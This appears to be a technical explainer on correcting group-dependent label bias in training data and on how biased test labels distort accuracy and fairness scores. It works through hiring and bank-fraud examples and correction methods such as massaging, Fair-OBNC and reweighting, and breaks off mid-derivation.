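# Whether correcting biased training labels reduces discriminatory predictions when the test data carries the same bias

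## The question and the ideas it rests on

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcomes used to train a machine-learning model are wrong more often for one group of people than for another. One remedy is to correct these records before training. Checking whether the correction worked is difficult because the test data usually come from the same original records and have the same bias.

Hiring is a simple example. A company wants software to screen job applicants, and it has ten years of files, each with an applicant's details and a hiring manager's decision. Over those years the managers turned down some women who could have done the job. The company trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into yes and no. The classifier learns to reproduce the managers' decisions, including the unfair ones. The company notices the bias, applies a procedure meant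 to correct it in the training files, and retrains the classifier. It then tests the new version on files it had set aside, which is standard practice. But the same managers decided those cases too, so when the new version recommends a capable woman whom they rejected, the recommendation is counted as a mistake.

### True labels and recorded labels

The true label is the one a person would have had without discrimination, and the recorded label is the one in the file. Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied, and half of each group was qualified. The managers said yes to all 50 qualified men, to 35 of the 50 qualified women, and to nobody else. The other 15 qualified women have a true label of yes but a recorded label of no.

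Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, also assume that unbiased labels exist but are never observed, because someone who meant to be accurate but was biased against certain groups replaced them with other labels. This assumption is more plausible in some settings than in others. Whether a released defendant committed another offence is a fact, even if the police record only arrests. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, point to surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The assumption is harder to defend in hiring, where a rejected woman's true label describes how she would have performed in a job she never held. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in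 *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, add that success in a job is itself ambiguous, and that employers typically see it only in the people they hired.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls a model's error rate "risk" when it is measured against correct labels and a "disagreement rate" when the labels may be faulty. On its set-aside files, the company measures the model's disagreement rate with its managers.

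In symbols, write $y$ for the true label, $\tilde{y}$ for the recorded label and $g$ for the group, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Label bias means that the chance of $\tilde{y} \neq y$ depends on $g$. The flip rate measures how much. For a group's true positives it is

$$f_g = P(\tilde{y}=0 \mid y=1,\, g),$$

which is how Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, define it for the disadvantaged group. A matching rate covers true negatives recorded as positive. In the example the flip rate is 15/50, or 30%, for qualified women and zero for qualified men.

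Nobody can calculate that 30% from the files, because the denominator is the number of qualified women and the files record only the number accepted. A company could have the same counts and a flip rate of zero if only 35 women were qualified and the managers accepted them all. Estimating label bias therefore requires something beyond the recorded labels, either better data or an assumption about how the groups compare.

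### Which labels go wrong

Research on label noise, or errors in labels, classifies it by what the chance of an error depends on. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes the usual scheme, in which noise is "completely at random" if every label has the same chance of being wrong, "at random" if the chance depends on the label, and "not at random" if it also depends on the person's features. For discrimination, the feature that matters is group membership. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) study error rates that vary with both the true class and the group in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. Their real-world examples include employers who read a résumé differently depending on the ethnic origin they infer from the name, and doctors who diagnose women less accurately than men.

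The probability that a label is wrong, $P(\tilde{y} \neq y)$, is a single number $\eta$ under random noise. It varies by class under class-dependent noise, written $\eta_y$, and by both class and group under group-dependent noise, written $\eta_{y,g}$.

The 200 applicants show why the distinction matters. Each of these processes produces 15 wrong labels, exactly or on average:

- A clerk mistypes 7.5% of all decisions. The recorded share of acceptances stays at about 50% for men and for women.
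- Strict managers reject 15% of qualified applicants, whatever their sex. The recorded share falls to about 42.5% for both.
- Biased managers reject 30% of qualified women and no qualified men. The recorded share is 50% for men and 35% for women.

Only the biased managers create a gap between the groups. If the shares of qualified men and women differed, the clerk and the strict managers would distort the existing gap but would still treat equally qualified people alike. Counting wrong labels or measuring the overall noise rate cannot distinguish these cases.

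Diochnos explains that random noise in the test labels preserves the expected ordering of models, so with enough test data the better model should still score higher. Group-dependent noise can change that ordering, because a model is marked correct when it makes the same mistakes as the managers.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) defines label bias as changing the labels of people who remain in the data, whereas selection bias changes who is in the data. In the hiring example from *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019), label bias changes a qualified woman's label from yes to no, and selection bias removes her file.

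### A documented case: cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known real example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra attention. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such algorithm's inputs and predictions alongside patients' outcomes. Its developers wanted to predict need, but the label they used was the next year's medical spending. Judged by spending, the algorithm showed little racial bias: at the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than white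 patients with the same number of conditions, because of unequal access to care and other differences in how the health system dealt with them. In a simulation that removed the gap in health at equal scores, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A count of diagnosed conditions could miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on more than 3.5 million patients. The label here is a poor proxy rather than a record of someone's unfair verdict, but testing against it hides the bias just as it does for the hiring company, and the researchers could detect the bias only because they had a second, better label for the same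 people.

A model can be skewed for reasons other than biased labels. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's", is usually presented as a case of biased hiring records. Isley and colleagues suggest another possible cause: if the data leave out something relevant to the job that differs between men and women, a model may use signs of gender in its place even with perfect labels, so correcting labels would not help. They saw a hint of this in their own work on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They trained a model to predict admissions officers' scores, which they treated as correct, from numerical summaries of the application text, then edited applications to look male or female. The male versions scored 0.64 points lower on a scale from 4 to 20, with a wide margin of 0.56 either way. A model with a broader set of features showed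 almost no difference.

### Scores for fairness and for prediction

Most of the scores rest on two rates, worked out separately for each group. Write $\hat{y}$ for the model's prediction. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the model accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1,\, g), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=0,\, g).$$

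Suppose a model screens the 200 applicants. It accepts 45 of the 50 qualified men and 10 of the 50 unqualified men, so the men's acceptance rates are 0.9 and 0.2. It accepts 30 of the 50 qualified women and 5 of the 50 unqualified women, so the women's rates are 0.6 and 0.1. Four fairness gaps follow, with $g=0$ for men and $g=1$ for women.

| Gap | Formula | Plain reading | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
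| Demographic parity | $\lvert P(\hat{y}=1 \mid g=0) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid g=1) \rvert$ | How far apart the groups' acceptance rates are | 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity | $\lvert \mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1 \rvert$ | How much better a qualified person's chances are in one group | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Predictive equality | $\lvert \mathrm{FPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_1 \rvert$ | How much more often one group's unqualified members get through | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.10 |
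| Equalized odds | $\max(\lvert \mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1 \rvert, \lvert \mathrm{FPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_1 \rvert)$ | The larger of the equal opportunity and predictive equality gaps | 0.30 |

Some papers define equal opportunity through the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the model rejects. That rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the gap between groups is the same size with either rate.

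The demographic parity gap is the only measure in the table whose formula does not contain $y$. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) confirms in experiments that label bias in the test data does not change this gap but does skew scores that use labels. However, the gap also ignores qualifications. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other were actually qualified, a flawless model would have a demographic parity gap of 0.20 and score zero on every other measure in the table.

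Absolute values can hide an overcorrection. A correction that turns a gap of 0.20 against women into one of 0.20 against men would appear to have done nothing. The signed difference is therefore worth reporting too, as Legast and colleagues do for demographic parity.

None of these gaps measures whether the model is any good. A model that rejects everybody scores a perfect zero on all four. So a fairness test also needs a score for prediction, and a common choice is the AUC, short for "area under the curve" (the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off for acceptance moves). Most classifiers produce a numerical score $s$ before they produce a yes or no, and the AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one:

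$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_i > s_j \mid y_i = 1,\, y_j = 0),$$

with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gets 1. Coin-flipping gets 0.5, and so does the model that gives everybody the same score.

In practice one computes the AUC from ranks. Fogliato and colleagues give a formula that can be rearranged as follows. With $n_1$ positives, $n_0$ negatives, and $R_1$ the sum of the positives' ranks when the lowest score has rank 1,

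$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{R_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,n_1(n_1+1)}{n_0\, n_1}.$$

If two of five applicants are qualified and they rank third and fifth, then $R_1 = 8$ and the AUC is (8 − 3)/6, or 5/6. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because the model correctly orders five of the six pairs that contain one qualified and one unqualified applicant.

All four gaps depend on where the company sets the cut-off between yes and no, but the AUC does not. Moving the cut-off can shrink or widen every gap, so the model with the smaller gap at one cut-off may have the larger gap at another.

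### Three situations at test time

Label correction means changing or reweighting the recorded training labels to bring them closer to the true ones. The test compares an uncorrected model, trained on the labels as recorded, with a corrected model, trained with the same learning algorithm after correction. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, ran this comparison for six correction methods. They took datasets whose labels they assumed to be right, added label errors that depended on group, and applied each method to the resulting training data.

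Because they knew the original labels, they could also grade the correction itself. Their reconstruction score is the share of labels that match the original after correction,

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,y^{c}_i = y_i\,],$$

where $y^{c}_i$ is the corrected label of person $i$ and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The hiring files, left alone, would already score 185/200, or 0.925, with every one of the errors falling on a qualified woman. A high score is thus compatible with a lot of discrimination, and outside an experiment nobody can compute it.

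What the models face at test time is a separate matter, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues distinguish three situations.

In one situation, the discrimination that shaped the training data is still present when the test data are collected. Only a biased test set, meaning held-out data with recorded labels, is available for testing. The hiring company is in this situation.

In another case, the discrimination has since ended and the new labels are correct. The models are then tested on a clean test set, which is held-out data with true labels or at least less biased ones. Experimenters can create this situation by adding bias to only the training labels. Outside the laboratory, it requires something like a dual-label dataset, which has both a biased and a less biased label for each person. Legast and colleagues describe such datasets as very scarce.

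In the remaining situation, the discrimination has ended but no clean labels exist, so the tester applies a correction method to the test labels as well. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the same method on the training and test labels and warned readers to interpret the results carefully. This kind of test can be circular, because if the method wrongly changes a certain kind of label in both sets, the corrected model is scored as correct for reproducing the error.

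Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked whether, when the bias persists in the test data, the corrected model's predictions are less discriminatory than the uncorrected model's, judged against the recorded labels, and whether this happens without a significant loss of predictive performance. They gave no figure for "significant", so anyone repeating the test has to decide beforehand how large a fall in AUC would count.

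## Choosing a method to correct the training labels

Every correction method infers the true labels from the recorded ones, so it relies on an assumption about which labels are wrong, and that assumption may be false. General methods for correcting label noise assume that a wrong label differs from the labels of similar cases. Methods built for fairness usually assume that the groups should have equal shares of positive labels.

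### General noise correctors

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues (2023) compared six methods from research on labelling mistakes of all kinds. Three of them appeared together in *Label noise correction methods* by Nicholson, Zhang and colleagues (2015).

The simplest method is *polishing labels*. It trains several models on different samples of the training data, then replaces each person's label with the one most models predict.

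*Self-training correction* starts with a filter that splits the data into apparently clean and noisy cases. A model trained on the clean cases estimates how likely each noisy case's label is to be right. The method corrects the label least likely to be right, moves that case to the clean set and repeats. It stops once it has corrected the proportion of labels that the user set in advance.

*Clustering-based correction* first groups similar people into clusters without using their labels. It does this many times, with a different number of clusters each time. For each cluster, it gives the members a weight for every label, which depends on the cluster's size and favours its most common label. It then adds up each person's weights across all the runs and assigns the label with the largest total. In their own tests, Nicholson and colleagues found that only this method consistently improved the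 labels, the resulting models and the AUC. The other two methods helped in some cases.

*Bayesian entropy correction* trains several Bayesian classifiers, which estimate a probability for each label, and measures how uncertain they are about each person. With two labels and a probability $p$ of yes, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A prediction with a probability of 95% has an entropy of 0.29, and one with a probability of 60% has an entropy of 0.97. If the entropy is below a threshold and the predicted label differs from the recorded one, the method changes the recorded label. It repeats these steps until it meets a stopping rule.

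*Ordering-based correction*, or OBNC, trains an ensemble, meaning a set of classifiers that vote. If $v$ classifiers vote and $v_y$ of them vote for the recorded label, the margin is

$$M = \frac{2v_y - v}{v}.$$

Suppose a person's recorded label is no, but 90 of 100 classifiers vote yes. Then $v_y = 10$ and the margin is −0.8. If only 55 voted yes, the margin would be −0.1. OBNC takes the people whose recorded label most classifiers voted against, ranks them with the largest absolute margin first, and changes the labels of the first $K$, where the user chooses $K$.

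*Hybrid correction* clusters the data and gives each cluster a label. People whose recorded label matches their cluster's label form a high-confidence set. The method uses this set to train two very different models, a clustering algorithm that starts from labelled examples and a co-training model in which two classifiers supply each other with labels. When both models agree on a label for someone outside the set, the method gives that person the label and adds them to the set. It continues until everyone is in the set or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

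### How a general corrector can miss discrimination

All six methods look for labels that don't fit a pattern, but discrimination is itself a pattern. If managers regularly reject a certain kind of woman, a model trained on their decisions learns to predict those rejections, so the unfair labels fit the pattern the model has learned.

The managers in the hiring example reject 30% of qualified women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women share a profile, say a good degree but little experience, and 60 of each are qualified. The managers accept 60 of the men and 42 of the women. An ensemble with access to the applicants' sex will vote yes for the men and no for the women, so polishing labels would mark all 100 men yes and all 100 women no. The gap in acceptance rates within this profile would grow from 18 percentage points to 100, and the 42 women the managers accepted would lose their positive labels.

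The same ensemble works well in clear cases. If all 100 women with a stronger profile are qualified and the managers accept 70, the ensemble votes yes and the corrector corrects the other 30 labels. The ensemble does harm on borderline profiles, which at a flip rate of 30% are those where between 50% and about 71% of the women are qualified.

Removing sex from the ensemble's features would help with the first profile, because 102 of the 200 applicants have a recorded yes and the ensemble would vote yes for all of them. But other features often reveal a person's sex. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees on census data to predict high incomes. The gap between men and women in positive predictions was 16.5 percentage points with sex among the features and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, removing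 sex cut the gap by about half, from 34.9 points to 17.9.

Sengamedu and Pham offer a more direct test in *FAIRLABEL*. Their method trains a model only on the favoured group, applies it to the disadvantaged group, and changes that group's no labels to yes wherever the model predicts yes. They compared this with a model trained on everybody, again changing only the disadvantaged group's no labels. On synthetic data with known bias, the rate of correct changes was 86.7% for FairLabel and 71.9% for the comparison, though FairLabel also made slightly more wrong changes. The method relies on the favoured group's labels being fair and on the same features indicating merit in both groups. An optional second step reverses the procedure to change undeserved yes labels in the favoured group to no.

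*Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) added errors to 15 datasets and found that many models coped well with random errors, in one case at a noise rate of 40%. Errors concentrated in a subgroup did more harm, lowering the AUC of one type of neural network by 4.4% on average at a noise rate of only 7%. The ensembles inside general correctors are ordinary models, so they are likely to have the same weakness.

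### Massaging

Massaging, a method from Kamiran and Calders, starts from the gap between the groups. It changes some of the disadvantaged group's negatives to positives (promotions) and an equal number of the favoured group's positives to negatives (demotions), so the total number of positives stays the same. If the gap in recorded positive rates is $d$, the groups have $n_0$ and $n_1$ members, and $n = n_0 + n_1$, the number of pairs to change is

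$$m = d \cdot \frac{n_0\, n_1}{n}.$$

Suppose 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men have positive labels. The gap is 0.20, so $m$ = 0.20 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 10. Changing ten women's labels from negative to positive and ten men's from positive to negative leaves both groups with 40% positive labels.

To decide whose labels to change, the method trains a ranker, a model that scores everyone's chance of a positive label. It then switches the highest-scoring women with negative labels to positive and the lowest-scoring men with positive labels to negative. Kamiran and Calders chose people near the borderline because changing their labels should reduce accuracy the least. That reason is not evidence that these particular people were treated unfairly.

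The equal rates look the same whether or not the method picked the right people. The number of wrong labels depends on who was really qualified:

| True situation | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after massaging |
|---|---|---|
| 40 women and 40 men qualified; managers rejected 10 qualified women and accepted 10 unqualified men | 20 | 0 to 40, depending on the ranker |
| 50 women and 50 men qualified; managers rejected 20 qualified women | 20 | 20 to 40, depending on the ranker |
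| 30 women and 50 men qualified; managers made no mistakes | 0 | 20 |

Massaging can reduce the number of errors only in the top row. If the managers wrongly rejected ten women but didn't favour any unqualified men, massaging with even a perfect ranker would correct those ten women's labels but wrongly demote ten men.

Closing the gap between two groups can also widen the gap between two others. Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten job applicants, five of each sex, where four men and two women have positive labels. One swap leaves three of each sex with positive labels, by changing a native woman's label to positive and a non-native man's to negative. The ranker had given him the lowest score among the men with positive labels. The swap also raises the number of natives with positive labels from five of six to all six, and lowers the number of non-natives from one of four to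 none.

The choice of learning algorithm matters because correcting labels has less effect on algorithms that are less sensitive to individual labels. Kamiran and Calders tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a person's label from those of the $k$ most similar people. As they increased $k$ from 1 to 19, both accuracy and the gap between groups rose.

### Fair-OBNC and the bank-fraud study

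*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. It ranks suspicious labels as OBNC does, but changes a label only if the change narrows the gap between groups. The user can keep the sensitive attribute and related features out of the ensemble. The user can also compute the margin from the classifiers' average score instead of their votes, which produces fewer ties.

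The user sets a disparity target $D$. If the overall share of positives is $P$, each group's share should end up between $P(1-D)$ and $P(1+D)$. In the example above $P$ is 0.40, so a target of 0.05 gives a range from 0.38 to 0.42. The women need eight promotions and the men eight demotions. The algorithm then works down the ranked list:

1. If the person is a woman with a negative label and the women still need promotions, change the label and reduce the number needed by one.
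2. If the person is a man with a positive label and the men still need demotions, do the same.
3. Otherwise leave the label alone and go on to the next person.

The method stops changing labels when both groups are in range, when it has changed the largest share of labels the user allows, or when the margins fall below a threshold. If the maximum is 5%, for example, it could change only 10 of the 200 labels and would stop before reaching the target. It can also run out of labels to change, because it considers only people whose recorded label the ensemble voted against.

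To test the method, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a dataset of applications to open bank accounts, in which a positive label means fraud and about 1% of cases are positive. They compared applicants aged 50 or over with younger ones, two groups of roughly equal size. They shuffled the age column to remove any real link between age and fraud. They then kept the younger group's labels correct and, in separate runs, changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the older group's negative labels, positive labels or both.

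The researchers compared Fair-OBNC with the original OBNC, massaging, no correction, and several methods that resample the data or alter its features. They ran each method with 50 randomly chosen configurations and averaged the results instead of selecting the best configuration, because a validation set with noisy labels may favour the wrong one. They tested the models on clean labels and counted the 1% of cases with the highest scores as predicted fraud.

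The table gives the reconstruction scores for noise on negative labels, which mislabels honest older applicants as fraudsters. The scores in the no-correction column are calculated from the group sizes and the fraud rate.

| Noise rate | No correction (approx.) | Original OBNC | Massaging | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.975 | 0.752 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| 10% | 0.951 | 0.773 | 0.949 | 0.961 |
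| 20% | 0.901 | 0.813 | 0.899 | 0.924 |

The original OBNC did badly because it changed about 27% of all labels on average, far more than were wrong. Its score rose with the noise rate only because the number of wrong labels came closer to the number it changed.

Massaging's 0.974 is less impressive when compared with doing nothing. At 5% noise, before any correction, 5% of honest older applicants and none of the honest younger ones had a false fraud label. After massaging, 2.6% of the older group and 2.5% of the younger group did. Massaging had spread the errors across both groups, much as in the second row of the hiring table. Fair-OBNC left false labels on 2.9% of honest older applicants and 1.1% of honest younger ones, so it removed errors overall. But it also relabelled 20% of the older fraudsters as honest, compared with 6% for massaging.

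The study measured fairness with the demographic parity ratio, which divides the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, so that 1 means equal rates. Although massaging had nearly equalised the labels between the groups, the ratio in the models' predictions fell to zero at every noise level. Massaging had relabelled the younger applicants who scored highest with the ranker, and the trained models gave similar applicants very high scores. Because the cut-off was the top 1%, everyone predicted to be a fraudster was a younger applicant. With groups of equal size, that means about 2% of younger applicants and 0% of older ones, a demographic parity gap of only 0.02. When positives are rare, the gap can be small even if one group receives all the positive predictions, so the ratio is worth reporting as well.

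Fair-OBNC raised the ratio by an average of 150% compared with models trained on the noisy labels, but slightly lowered the true positive rate. Prevalence sampling did about as well without correcting any labels, by resampling the data until the groups had equal shares of positives. However, Fair-OBNC had the better ratio at 10% noise. The researchers ran no significance tests, and their noise was random within the older group. Such noise is easier to spot than discrimination that follows a profile.

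### Limits of the reconstruction score

When the researchers changed only positive labels, marking some of the older group's fraud cases as legitimate, Fair-OBNC and massaging both had reconstruction scores of at least 0.998 but corrected almost none of the errors. At a noise rate of 20%, 19.4% of the older group's genuine fraud cases still had the wrong label after Fair-OBNC, and 19.3% after massaging. The scores were high because fraud is so rare that these errors make up about 0.1% of the data, and leaving them all in place would score about 0.999.

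Even a corrector that restores many labels may not change the model much. In the 2023 comparison by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, OBNC reconstructed the labels best of the six general methods, yet models trained on its labels were barely distinguishable from those trained on uncorrected labels. Clustering-based correction scored lower on reconstruction but reduced discrimination the most, though it also lowered AUC. OBNC did far worse at reconstruction on the fraud data, where its $K$ did not suit the number of errors, so its ranking on one dataset is weak evidence of its ranking on another.

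When the true labels in an experiment are known, it is better to report the errors that remain after correction separately for each group and each true label, alongside the score without correction.

### Reweighting

Reweighting leaves the labels unchanged and changes how much each person counts in training, so the reconstruction score does not apply to it. The simplest version, which Kamiran and Calders call reweighing, weights each combination of group and label by its expected share of the data if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share. In the example with 30 positive women and 50 positive men, the expected share of positive women is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% and their actual share is 15%, so each counts 1.33 times. Each positive man counts 0.8 times. The weighted share of positives is then 40% in both groups, the same as after massaging.

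Jiang and Nachum derive their weights from a model of the biased labeller. They assume that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they can be, given a certain amount of bias. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Under this assumption, weights can undo the bias. For the protected group, a number $\lambda$ determines them:

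$$w_{\text{positive}} = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{1+e^{\lambda}}, \qquad w_{\text{negative}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}.$$

The algorithm first trains a model with $\lambda = 0$ and equal weights. If the model's positive rate for the group is below the overall rate, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, recalculates the weights and trains again. The user chooses the step size and the number of rounds.

Suppose women are the only protected group and sex is the only feature. The process settles at $\lambda \approx 0.85$, where positive women have a weight of 0.7 and negative women 0.3. Since 30 × 0.7 and 70 × 0.3 both equal 21, the women's weighted positive share is 50%, which matches the men's. Massaging brought both groups to 40%, so the two methods imply different true labels for the same files.

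Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. The proof requires the true labels to satisfy the chosen fairness criterion, which for demographic parity means that women and men are actually qualified at equal rates. It also requires a particular form of bias, which in this example lowers every woman's odds of a positive label by the same factor. Managers who reject a flat 30% of qualified women do not meet this condition, because they lower the odds of the strongest candidates most.

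The method worked well in a test where the correct target was known. Jiang and Nachum changed a random 20% of the training labels in a set of handwritten digits to "2", then gave the algorithm the correct share of 2s, 10%. Accuracy on the true labels was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% without correction and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. An employer could not set the target this way, because the true share of qualified women is unknown.

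Jiang and Nachum see a legal advantage too, since changing labels could be interpreted as training on falsified data.

### Newer correctors

Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, add information about each person's neighbours. Their method links every person to the ten most similar people and strengthens the links inside tight clusters. It then scores each label for correction:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha(1 - M_i) + \beta L_i + \gamma\,\Delta DP_i.$$

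Here $M_i$ is high when a classifier is confident about person $i$, $L_i$ measures how much the person's label differs from their neighbours' labels, and $\Delta DP_i$ is the change in the demographic parity ratio if the label is flipped. The first term prioritises people the classifier is unsure about, whereas OBNC starts with the labels that its most confident predictions contradict. The last term is the same for everyone with the same group and label, so it helps decide which group's labels to change but not which individuals in that group were wronged. A disparity target, as in Fair-OBNC, determines how many labels to flip.

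On the same bank-fraud data with 5% noise, the AUC on clean labels was 0.874 for GFLC and 0.813 for Fair-OBNC. At 20% noise, it was 0.799 for GFLC and 0.752 for Fair-OBNC. GFLC's demographic parity ratio stayed close to 1 at every cut-off, while Fair-OBNC's fell towards zero at high cut-offs. However, the comparison gives GFLC an advantage, because Sulaiman and Roy ran GFLC with one chosen set of weights (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2) but averaged Fair-OBNC's results over 50 random configurations.

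*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) trains a model under the user's stated assumption about how the bias arose. One experiment used celebrity photographs with unreliable labels for whether the mouth was slightly open. Training on cleaned labels improved the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, by 10.18%. The method achieved part of that gain without the cleaned labels. It did much better when the assumed bias depended on three related attributes, such as smiling, than when it depended on any one of them. How well the method works therefore depends on how well the user understands the source of the errors.

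General label correctors are also improving, mostly on images. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) presents Relabeler, which reduced the share of wrong labels in a standard image dataset from 40% to 7%, while two earlier methods left about 25%. Those earlier methods had left only about 10% when the errors were random, but did much worse when the errors depended on the class or the image. A corrector's record on random errors is therefore weak evidence that it can find discrimination. Relabeler was tested on harder errors, but these did not follow social groups either.

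### Choosing without knowing the flip rate

| Method | In its favour | What the user must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing labels | Simple; no quota of labels to change | That the majority vote is free of the bias |
| Self-training correction | Changes the least credible labels first | The share of labels to correct |
| Clustering-based correction | Groups people without using their labels; strongest reduction in discrimination among the six general methods | The range of cluster numbers |
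| Bayesian entropy correction | Changes only labels about which the classifiers are confident | The entropy threshold and stopping rule |
| OBNC | Can restore many labels if the quota is right | The number of labels to change |
| Hybrid correction | Needs two different models to agree; best balance of AUC and fairness among the six | The number of clusters and rounds |
| Massaging | Equalises the recorded rates exactly, with few changes | That the true rates are equal, and that one group's gains match the other's losses |
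| Fair-OBNC | Limits the changes to suspicious labels that widen the gap | The disparity target, maximum share of changes and margin threshold |
| Reweighting | Leaves the records intact; works with most learning algorithms | The fairness criterion that the true labels satisfy |
| FairLabel | Keeps one group's biased labels out of the model that corrects them | The direction of the bias and the cut-off for a flip |
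| GFLC | Uses neighbours as well as a classifier | Three weights, the number of neighbours and the disparity target |

When discrimination is suspected, a method that takes account of groups is a better starting point than a general corrector, which can serve as a comparison. Reweighting suits an organisation that is not allowed to alter its records. Fair-OBNC is more suitable if somebody can review its list of the people whose labels it proposes to change. Massaging needs extra care when positives are rare or the cut-off is high.

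Several of these settings amount to guesses at the flip rate. If the managers accepted no unqualified women, the true share of qualified women is the recorded share divided by $1 - f$, where $f$ is the flip rate. With a recorded share of 30%, massaging's result of 40% implies a flip rate of 25%, and reweighting's result of 50% implies a flip rate of 40%. An employer with outside evidence, such as a blind review of a sample of old applications, could use it to set the target. A flip rate of one third would put the women's true share at 45%, which would require 15 promotions, and no demotions if there is no sign that unqualified men were accepted.

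Without such evidence, tuning on held-out files does not help, because they carry the managers' bias too. It is more honest to set a plausible range of flip rates before training, correct the labels once for each value, and test all the resulting models.

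## What biased test labels do to accuracy and fairness scores

Suppose a test set contains two groups of 1,000 people, A and B, and half of each group is qualified. The recorded labels are right for everyone in group A, but in group B, 100 of the 500 qualified people are recorded as unqualified, a flip rate of 20%. The tester compares a perfect model, which predicts everyone's true label, with a copying model, which predicts everyone's recorded label and so reproduces the discrimination exactly.

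| Score | Perfect model, recorded labels | Perfect model, true labels | Copying model, recorded labels | Copying model, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 points |
| Predictive equality gap | 16.7 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds gap | 16.7 points | 0 | 0 | 20 points |

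On the recorded labels, the perfect model appears to make 100 mistakes among 2,000 people. All 100 are qualified people in group B whom it accepts but whose recorded label is "no", so they count as false positives. Group B has 600 recorded negatives, so its measured false positive rate is 100/600, or 16.7%, compared with zero for group A. The copying model looks flawless on the recorded labels apart from its demographic parity gap, but it rejects a fifth of the people in group B who are truly qualified.

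Only the demographic parity gap ranks the two models correctly here, and it does so because the groups are equally qualified. If only 400 people in group B were qualified, the copying model would be perfect, even though the records would be the same.

### From true rates to measured rates

Real models fall between these two, so we need a formula to calculate their scores. For a single group, let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of people whose true label is positive. Let $t$ and $u$ be the model's true and false positive rates against the true labels. Let $f$ be the label flip rate for people who are truly positive, and $e$ the rate for people who are truly negative.

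The derivation assumes that label flips are random within each group and class. Among the truly qualified members of a group, having a wrong label is then unrelated to the model's prediction, and the same is true among the unqualified.

The recorded positives are then a mixture. True positives that kept their label make up a share $\pi(1-f)$ of the group, and the model accepts them at rate $t$. True negatives that gained a positive label make up a share $(1-\pi)e$, and the model accepts them at rate $u$. Dividing the accepted by the total gives the measured true positive rate:

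$$\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}} = \frac{\pi(1-f)\,t + (1-\pi)e\,u}{\pi(1-f) + (1-\pi)e}.$$

The same steps for the recorded negatives give the measured false positive rate:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}} = \frac{\pi f\,t + (1-\pi)(1-e)\,u}{\pi f + (1-\pi)(1-e)}.$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, use a more compact form. If $\alpha$ is the share of recorded positives that are truly negative, and $\beta$ the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive, then

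$$\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}} = (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha u, \qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}} = \beta t + (1-\beta)\,u.$$

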